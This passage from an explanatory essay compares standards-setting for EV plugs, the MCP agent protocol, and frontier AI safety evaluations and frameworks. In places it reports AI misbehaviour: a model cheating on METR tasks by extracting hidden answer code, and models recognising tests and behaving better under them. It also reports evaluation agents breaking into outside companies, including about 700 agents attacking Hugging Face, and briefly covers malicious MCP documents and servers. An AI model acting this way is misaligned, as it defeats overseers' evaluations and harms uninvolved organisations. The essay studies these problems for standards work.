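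Europe settled the question much earlier, through a 2014 European Union directive. From November 2017, new and renewed charging points had to offer a common connector: Type 2 for alternating current, and a version of CCS based on it for fast charging. Operators could also offer other connectors. Electric cars were a tiny share of sales when the directive passed, so few drivers had equipment to replace, although France had already installed public chargers with a rival socket. Tesla later sold its Model 3 in Europe with the European CCS inlet.

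The directive therefore brought compatibility sooner and probably spared most European drivers the cost of changing plugs. This does not prove that Europe chose the better plug, and the North American one, J3400, is smaller and easier to handle. But J3400 would have been a poor choice for Europe even if Europe had waited, because it covers only single-phase alternating current. Many European buildings have a three-phase supply, which Type 2 can use. At 230 volts and 16 amperes, a single-phase charger provides about 3.7 kilowatts and a three-phase charger about 11.

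Electric car sales don't show which approach was better either. Fuel prices, subsidies and emissions rules differ between the regions, and Tesla's early charging network gave North America an advantage that had little to do with standards policy. A fair comparison would isolate the losses that the connectors caused drivers and charging companies, and weigh them against any benefit from a better plug. On cost alone, Europe's early choice looks better, mainly because it came before most drivers and operators had anything to convert.

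### MCP and the AI companies

An AI agent is a system in which a model takes actions through other software, such as searching a company's files or changing a calendar. Before MCP, developers usually wrote a separate connection for each combination of AI application and outside service. Ten applications and 20 services would need 200 connections. With a common protocol, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 30. A client in the application sends requests to a server, a program that provides the service's data or tools.

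Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced the protocol in November 2024. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, announced its support on 26 March 2025, reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). News of Google's adoption followed on 9 April, according to the references in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*.

By December 2025, MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The official software kits for Python and TypeScript had more than 97 million downloads a month. In July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads across the four best-supported languages. Downloads greatly overstate the number of developers, because automated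 systems fetch the same software repeatedly, but MCP was clearly in wide use.

### Security rules added afterwards

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) had no rules for authentication, which establishes who is making a request, or authorization, which determines what they may do. Developers could devise their own rules for both.

The omission was reasonable for the original use. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, explains that Anthropic designed it for a single application exchanging data with a program on the same computer. Such a program usually runs with the user's own permissions, so a separate login would add little. But when servers moved onto the internet, they needed a way to tell one user from another.

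The protocol's published change logs show how the rules developed:

| Version | Authorization and security | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Left to developers | |
| March 2025 | First authorization rules; labels for read-only and destructive tools | Batching of requests added |
| June 2025 | Separate login services; access tokens tied to one server | Batching removed |
| November 2025 | A simpler way for clients to identify themselves; permissions requested in stages | Formal governance; experimental support for long tasks |
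| July 2026 | Checks on which login service has replied; credentials tied to that service | Sessions removed; at least 12 months between deprecation and removal |

The Model Context Protocol (2025) got its first authorization rules in March, four months after launch and on the same day as OpenAI's announcement, though SiliconANGLE described the change as an upgrade. Later fixes came after the protocol had begun to be widely used.

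The March rules used OAuth, an established method for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user logs in, and a login service issues the application a token that works as a temporary pass. In the March design, each MCP server was meant to act as its own login service. A company with 40 servers would have had 40 programs issuing tokens, even if its staff already logged in to everything else through one service.

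On 7 April, 12 days after the March release, a contributor, localden (2025), proposed leaving that job to a separate login service, and the June version included this change. There had been little time to learn from using the March version, so login specialists probably recognized the problem by reading the design, as outside cryptographers did with WEP, and could have done so before its release.

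The June version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) also required clients to specify which server they wanted a token for. Suppose an assistant connects to a payroll server and a malicious recipe server, both of which use the same login service. Without this rule, the recipe server might receive a token that also worked for payroll and use it to read salaries. The rule lets the payroll server detect that the token was meant for another server and refuse it.

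The July 2026 version addressed a related attack, in which a client that uses many login services is tricked into sending one service's login code to another. The client must now compare the name in a login service's reply with the name it recorded earlier. But according to the change log of the Model Context Protocol (2026), this check is required only if the reply includes a name, and login services are advised, not required, to include one. The maintainers plan to make clients reject replies without a name in a future version. Doing so immediately would have cut users off from login services that had not yet been updated, so the late fix leaves a gap in protection until they are.

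The IETF published the methods behind both repairs in 2020 and 2022, before MCP existed. Anthropic could not have known exactly how people would use MCP, but it did not have to invent these methods.

Developers also take time to adopt a fix after it is published. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November version. Authorization addresses only part of the risk. It can limit which files an agent may open, but a malicious document may still cause the model to misuse the access it has. Labels for destructive tools help only a little, because each server labels its own tools and a malicious server can label a destructive tool read-only.

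### Replacing part of the core

In the July 2026 version, MCP's maintainers removed sessions, which had been a basic part of the protocol's design from the start. In a session, the client and server exchange information once, and later requests rely on it. This works well on a single computer, but a busy internet service spreads its requests across many, and without shared storage, only the computer that stored the session can handle the later requests. Each request now carries the information the server needs, so any of the computers can answer it.

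Existing software that depended on sessions had to change. The maintainers froze the text on 21 May and published it on 28 July, which left about ten weeks for testing. On the day of publication they also released updated software kits for the four main languages, which saved many developers from rewriting the connection themselves. Developers who had relied on session identifiers still had to update their code, as did early users of the experimental feature for long tasks, because that feature changed at the same time.

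So wide adoption does not make every part of a design permanent. The maintainers did not have to persuade anyone to leave MCP for a rival. They could replace sessions because one project controlled both the specification and the most popular software for using it, and because companies can update software far more cheaply than they can replace charging inlets on cars.

In their announcement of the release candidate, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also said they did not intend breaking changes to be the norm. Under the new policy, at least 12 months must pass between the decision to deprecate a feature and its removal. A proposed change also cannot become final until the project has a matching test for it, a requirement similar to the IETF's demand for working programs. These rules should make MCP more dependable, but they also mean that a design mistake made now will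 take longer to remove.

### A neutral owner with the same maintainers

In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation, and Anthropic donated MCP to it. Eight founding members, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, joined at the top level, which cost $350,000 (Willison, *Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). By February 2026, the fund had 146 members and a board chair from Amazon (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

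The transfer makes it harder for Anthropic to close the protocol or change its terms to hurt a competitor, which matters to companies such as OpenAI that have built products on it. It changed less about who writes the protocol, since Anthropic said the governance model would stay the same and the existing maintainers would continue to run the project. The foundation is not a formal standards body like ISO, so MCP remains a de facto standard, though it now has a neutral owner.

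OpenAI and Google adopted MCP months before Anthropic transferred it, so neutral ownership cannot have been necessary for its early success. Competitors might still have been less willing to build on it if they had expected Anthropic to keep it. Neutral ownership is more likely to affect whether companies continue using the protocol.

### Government work on agent standards

The US government launched its own initiative on 17 February 2026, when MCP was already well established. The initiative, run by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, aims to help AI agents work securely and with one another. NIST described it in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. By then, MCP had been public for almost 15 months and under its new foundation for ten weeks.

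NIST plans to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols and fund or conduct research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It also wants the United States to lead in international standards bodies. NIST is sensibly leaving the protocols to industry rather than writing a replacement, which would have had the same problem as a new charging plug from SAE.

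NIST has the most room to contribute on security and identity. Comments on securing agents were due by 9 March 2026, and comments on a paper about agents' identity by 2 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). MCP's own rules on both subjects were still changing that July. NIST could, for example, specify how an agent proves which person it is acting for, and MCP's maintainers could add that method while keeping the rest of the protocol. Pillsbury expects such work to influence government purchasing and bank supervision, which would give companies a reason to adopt it even if they gained little by doing so alone.

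More documents from formal bodies will not necessarily help. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and reports that companies are unsure which rules to follow. Developers who already use MCP will probably look first at what its official software supports, so a formal standard for agent security is more likely to reach them if MCP's maintainers build it into that software.

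## How quickly frontier AI safety tests change

MCP's maintainers now wait at least 12 months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Tests of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can go out of use much faster. OpenAI recommended a test of coding ability in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. Developers use the results of such tests to decide which precautions a model needs, so a safety standard that prescribed one test could be obsolete by the time it was published.

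### What a safety standard could specify

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts evaluations by purpose in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A maximal capability evaluation tests for the most harmful things a model can do before its developer adds guardrails, and a safeguard evaluation tests what it can still do afterwards. An uplift study measures how much the model helps people. For example, one group might attempt a hazardous laboratory task with the model while another has only web search. The Forum acknowledges that current evaluations differ substantially in method, purpose and terminology.

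A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking evaluation results to safeguards and to decisions on training or release. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that the developer usually sets capability thresholds, levels of ability that it considers too dangerous without extra protection. The developer promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, and to stop if those safeguards are not good enough. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates three new models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and describes matching safeguards.

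A standard could therefore specify evaluations, thresholds, safeguards or containment. Containment means isolating a model during a test so that it cannot affect anything outside the test environment.

Some of the tests below measure only how well a model writes software, but they still matter for safety because a model that can complete long software projects unaided might speed up AI research or help someone break into computers. A test that marks correct answers wrong can make a capable model appear to be below a threshold, so the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. If the model has already seen the answers, the test overstates its ability.

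### Two coding benchmarks in two years

Each problem in SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, comes from a real change to open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of what is wrong, and writes a repair. Hidden tests then check whether the repair works and whether it breaks anything else. Some of these tests rejected correct repairs, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers per problem. In August 2024, it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

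Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% had serious faults that the earlier review had missed. In one case, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description did not mention.

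That percentage amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without having been trained on the answers, the highest score possible without memorization would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so any further gains might have come from memorization. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, which shows that those problems were in their training data.

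METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI repairs that passed the tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had longer tasks and fewer signs of contamination, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task would still have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%.

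OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge of when to drop one. But on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the independent research group Epoch AI also rates that benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI found much the same faults in both benchmarks, although it renamed some categories between the audits, and the checklist for finding bad problems lasted longer than either set of problems.

### One model, three results

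METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The chance of success on a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 1.2 hours. A time horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. One of the method's main creators at METR (2026) listed this among common misreadings and warned that people overstate the precision of the estimates.

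METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how it enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger set as "nearly saturated", meaning it had too few difficult tasks left to measure stronger models.

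In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Other choices mattered as much. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, or just over seven hours when tasks with public text are excluded. Counting all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered the estimate to nine hours, even though a model with those results would be better. The estimate fell because occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks.

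The method ran into a larger problem in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden code that gave away the answer. METR (2026) reported how the result depended on the scoring:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
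| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Across scoring rules, the highest value is about 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress doubles every four months. At that pace, a 24-fold difference equals about 18 months of progress.

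METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Relying on this evidence was reasonable because the model seemed to be well short of the threshold, but the same evidence would be a weak basis for a decision about a model close to it.

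A standard could specify how to score cheating, but the right rule depends on what the test is meant to show. Cheating should count as failure if the question is whether the model can do ordinary software work, but it could reasonably count as a capability if the question is what the model could do by getting around restrictions. A requirement to publish all three figures would probably last longer than a requirement to use one of them.

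Later work suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A safety threshold applies to a particular model, so it depends on that model's horizon, which is less reliable than the trend.

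Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR released another version on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". In one new task, models had to design evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that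 time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Even a precise time horizon would not settle that dispute, because it covers mainly tasks that a computer can mark.

### Comparing the intervals with an ISO standard

An ISO standard normally takes 18 to 36 months. A training chart from Standard Norge, Norway's standards body, shows up to 36 months on the default path and as few as nine on the shortest. The intervals for the tests were mostly shorter:

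| Method | Start | What happened next | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI published it in August 2024 | OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 | OpenAI withdrew its support in July 2026 | Under 5 months |
| METR's first task set | METR published results in March 2025 | METR enlarged the set in January 2026 | 10 months |
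| METR's enlarged task set | METR introduced it in January 2026 | METR got no robust result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 | 5 months |

If an ISO committee had begun a standard based on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, an 18-month schedule would have led to publication in February 2026, the month OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. A 36-month schedule would lead to publication in August 2027. Even the nine-month schedule would have been too slow for SWE-bench Pro, because a standard begun in February 2026 would have appeared in November, four months after OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark.

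These are only four intervals, and I would be wrong to treat them as a lifespan for AI tests in general.

The tests changed for two separate reasons. Models improved until the tests were too easy or too familiar, which a committee could not have prevented. But many of the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified were already faulty when it was released, and a slower review might have caught them.

Public review, which exposed weak encryption methods before anyone depended on them, is harder to apply to AI safety tests because problems and answers posted online can end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI now favours privately written problems, and about 85% of METR's tasks were private in March 2026. A standards committee could instead publish rules for checking problems, keeping them secret, scoring cheating and reporting uncertainty. The same rules could have applied to the two coding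 benchmarks and to every version of METR's task set.

### Tests that models recognize

A test can also lose its value when a model recognizes it and behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI studied training that reduced the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognized they were being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

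Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2.8%. If a later version recognizes 95% of the same tests, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%, even though the model still misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not recognize a test.

METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse problems. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It says that a traditional test before release cannot establish whether they have without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Monitoring models' written reasoning, one way to detect such behaviour, has also become less dependable.

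### What has settled in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks have changed less than the tests they rely on. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds and to apply safeguards. The broad procedure has survived several revisions, but many of the details have not:

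| Element | What developers broadly share | What differs or has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Test the model, compare the result with a threshold, add safeguards | Which tests to use and how to interpret them |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research | In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own |
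| Thresholds | Levels of dangerous capability | The names, number and wording of the levels |
| Inadequate safeguards | A need for stronger protection | Whether the developer must stop if competitors continue |

Poorly defined thresholds have been a persistent weakness. OpenAI's first framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with certain weapons, and Pistillo notes that observers could reasonably disagree about what this meant. Anthropic's 2024 framework had not yet defined its highest thresholds. Differences between companies also make their frameworks hard to compare.

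Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, basing the new version on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

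Anthropic faced a competitive disadvantage if it paused and other developers did not. It had not discovered that pausing was technically ineffective, so this change differs from the revision of a faulty benchmark. Waiting for better knowledge may improve the tests, but it is unlikely to settle what a developer should do when caution puts it at a disadvantage.

METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic shows that a threshold can be hard to apply even with access to a company's data. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

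This estimate could not show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold set at twice the earlier pace. Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatic acceleration", which leaves more room for disagreement. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Outsiders cannot easily check her reading. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers.

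### When the tests caused the harm

In 2026, several developers found that their tests had affected real companies. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during misconfigured tests.

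In a related incident at OpenAI in July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

The companies whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in any test. The incidents also disrupted safety work, because Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations while it improved its controls. Anthropic publicly disclosed its earliest incident more than three months after it happened. Until then, other developers had no public warning to check their own tests for the same mistake.

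A containment standard would plausibly have prevented some of the incidents caused by misconfiguration. It could have required someone outside the test team to confirm, before each run, that the model could reach only approved systems. Engineers have isolated computers from networks for decades, so a committee could have drawn on established practice. The same rule would also apply whichever benchmark was in use. But no study has compared developers with and without this check, and a company can misconfigure a standardized setup too.

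The case that a standard would have prevented the Hugging Face attack is weaker. OpenAI had already meant to isolate its agents, so a rule requiring only isolation would have added little. A useful standard would also have required specialists to try to break out of the test environment beforehand, and to try again for more capable models. It could also have required an alarm for unexpected outside connections. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

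## Europe's attempt and the proposals on when to standardize frontier AI safety

The European Union has moved early on standards for some kinds of AI but not others. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, its AI Act set compliance dates before the supporting standards existed. For general-purpose models, which include frontier AI, the EU has a voluntary code of practice and has not yet asked anyone to write a standard.

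### Compliance dates without standards

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be accurate but does not explain how to measure accuracy. Legislators expected technical experts to supply such details in standards and update them as methods improved, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*.

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support a law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows one receives a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that doubts the company's compliance must then disprove it. A company may instead interpret the law for itself, but without this protection.

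The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most of these dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due in April 2025 |
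| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends it to August 2025, and they miss it again |
| July 2026 | An amendment postponing the high-risk rules takes effect |
| October 2026 | The Commission lists the first harmonised standard |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, 16 months later than planned |
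| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply, a year later than planned |

The first deadline was probably unrealistic. It allowed 23 months, whereas a European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. For the first 14 of the 23 months, the committee was also writing standards for a law that was not yet final.

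When the Commission proposed the postponement, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the delay would ensure that standards and guidelines were ready before the rules applied. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions reports that technology companies had lobbied for looser rules. The official reason had a factual basis, since the standards were missing, but the delay was avoidable because companies could legally have complied without them.

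The Commission announced the first listing on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. Following it gives a presumption of conformity with only one article of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

Quality management probably came first because companies have had such procedures for decades and an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. The Commission found that the existing standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's, so it asked for a new one. Even on this mature subject, 41 months passed between the request and the listing. CEN and CENELEC were still working on the other standards that October. The postponed rules have fixed dates, so companies could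 again face obligations before all the standards are ready.

### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Independent experts had drafted a code of practice to help developers comply, and the final version appeared on 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that the code was adequate, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A developer can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity.

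As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It chose to test the code first, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as the quality management standard, the first result would arrive in mid-2030. At the European average of six years, it would arrive in 2033.

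Much of the code's safety section concerns procedure. One commitment requires developers of the riskiest models to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must describe the arrangement in a written safety framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. So although this part of the code comes early in AI's development, it draws on established practice.

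The Commission published that report 15 months after the code, partly because developers needed clarification of what the four responsibilities meant. The report includes a detailed checklist and covers some of the work left unfinished when the code was written quickly.

The EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with developers and expects to use its formal powers when these are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. In November 2026, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Oversight has gone ahead without a standard, though it is too early to judge how effective it is.

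### Applying the economic models to safety

Choi and the other economists did not have AI safety tests in mind, so applying their models to such tests is an inference, and the numbers here are only illustrations. In Choi's model, users weigh D, the network benefit of choosing together now, against what they could learn by trying two technologies.

D is small for safety tests. An evaluation, like a dairy's hygiene test, does not work better because a competitor uses it too. Developers do gain a little from using the same tests, because they can hire the same outside testers and satisfy several regulators with one set of results. Roberts and Ziosi add in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that customers and public opinion, as well as regulators, can press developers to adopt such standards.

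If D is zero, Choi's formula no longer includes a loss of compatibility. Trying different tests is then worthwhile whenever the better one would justify the switching cost, s, unless the two are certain to turn out equally good. But this assumes that developers switch to the better test once they know which it is.

Developers may well not switch to a better test, even when switching is worthwhile overall. Suppose a better test is worth 20 in total, mostly because it prevents harm to the public, and the developer receives only 4 of that. If switching costs 8, it would bring a net gain of 12 but leave the developer 4 worse off, so the developer keeps the old test. In Choi's model, the user receives the whole gap in value between two technologies. A developer that receives only a fifth of the gap would not switch until it reached 40, so worthwhile switches would be missed when the gap is between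 8 and 40. In Choi's numerical example, the range of missed switches was only 1 wide.

A law can narrow that range. If the presumption of conformity is worth at least 4 to the developer, the developer will switch. The presumption replaces the payment between users that Choi ruled out. But it also rewards companies for using whichever test the standard names, even after a better one appears, so a law can create lock-in that safety tests have little of on their own.

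Trying a test on a model in public use can also harm other people, because the test may miss a dangerous ability. This harm changes each technology's value in the first period, which Choi's formula leaves out because it is the same on average whether users experiment or agree on a standard at once. An early standard is just as untried as the alternatives, so the risk of harm does not by itself favour agreeing early. If experimenting is riskier, for instance because developers relax their safeguards during the trial, the extra harm counts against it. In the example where experimenting was better by 0.25 per user, extra harm of 0.25 per user would cancel the advantage.

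Choi's model leaves out a third option of keeping a proven safeguard or delaying release while researchers compare tests away from the public. NIST did something similar when it let cryptographers attack new encryption methods before anyone depended on them. The incidents of 2026 showed that AI needs secure containment even during the comparison.

A shared test can also spread its flaws to every developer that uses it. Suppose two developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each of two tests has a 10% chance of missing it. If both developers use the same test, the chance that both models pass is 10%. If they use different tests that fail independently, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance that at least one model passes rises from 10% to 19%. Separate tests are therefore better if two dangerous models would be much worse than one, but a shared test is better if a single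 model could cause a disaster. In the first case, D is partly negative, because using the same test has a disadvantage of its own.

Running both tests on both models is safer still, with only a 1% chance that either model passes both. That figure depends on r, the correlation between the tests. The second test adds little protection if both rely on the same public problems or if models recognize both as tests.

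Safety tests also become outdated, whereas Choi's technologies keep their value. The risk that a test will be useless by the second period acts like a lower d, the weight on the future. With D at 1, a one-in-five chance that both tests become useless has the same effect as lowering d from 1 to 0.8, the point at which experimenting lost its advantage in Choi's example. With D at zero, experimenting gains less but is still worthwhile.

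The trade-off therefore differs between parts of a safety standard. Regulators and outside testers benefit greatly from shared definitions and a common report format, and one sensible format is about as good as another. D is large and the gap is small, so it makes sense to agree on these parts early, although much of the benefit goes to people other than developers. For the tests themselves, D is small and the gap may be large, which favours trying several.

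### Established issues for formal bodies

Roberts and Ziosi reached a similar conclusion by interviewing 50 experts who write, use or compete with formal AI standards. Their case was fairness in language models. Most existing methods for reducing bias suit systems that sort people into categories. If such a system selects 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, a committee can write a rule about the difference. A language model produces text in many settings, so there is often no single rate to compare.

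Countries also disagree about which rule is right. Under the American four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's may indicate discrimination. In the example, women's rate is 76% of men's, so the system would fail. One interviewee said that Britain's equality laws would make it illegal to use a standard based on this rule there. An international committee that needs consensus would struggle to choose between such rules.

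The interviewees described a process that is hard to join and hard to speed up. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable taking part. Another contrasted company experts who work on standards for 80 hours a week with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Adding people slowed the work, because new members reopened questions the committee had almost settled. ISO has faster procedures, but they involve less scrutiny and are still slow compared with AI development.

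Roberts and Ziosi considered whether more agile bodies should replace the formal ones, as happened with internet standards. They rejected this because internet companies needed their products to connect, whereas AI companies have weaker reasons to write strong safety standards without outside pressure. Formal bodies already have links to governments and established certification schemes. Pushing these bodies to work much faster could weaken the consensus procedures that give their standards authority.

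They propose that formal bodies codify well-established "trailing-edge" issues, mainly as standards for procedures and management, while industry groups and government AI safety institutes write detailed "leading-edge" specifications and revise them as needed. For example, an ISO standard could require a developer to evaluate a model and document the result, while the industry group MLCommons supplied and updated the benchmark.

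The strongest argument for this division is speed, given how quickly benchmarks have gone out of use. The concern about values may apply less to frontier safety, since whether a model can reach the internet from its test environment is much less contentious than what counts as fair. Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that fairness may not represent other areas of AI. Their interviews also record experts' opinions of the process and don't test whether standards written this way work better.

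One suggested explanation for why OpenAI and some other AI companies were largely absent from formal committees is that their products did not need to connect with one another. That explanation has since become weaker, because the spread of MCP has given these companies a reason to cooperate on technical standards, although they have done so through a new foundation rather than ISO.

### Proposals to start sooner

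Other researchers want public bodies to begin work on standards for frontier AI now. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024), Kristina Fort argues that AI safety institutes are well placed to contribute because they have technical staff, government backing and the ability to bring others together. Fort considers three possible groups of participants: the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, those countries plus China, and a globally inclusive group. A smaller group would probably agree sooner, but its standards would cover fewer developers.

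Patricia Paskov and colleagues, in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), propose a dedicated group within the institutions that the AI Act created. They want evaluations to have four qualities:

- Internal validity: the result reflects what the test was meant to measure. The faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified fell short here.
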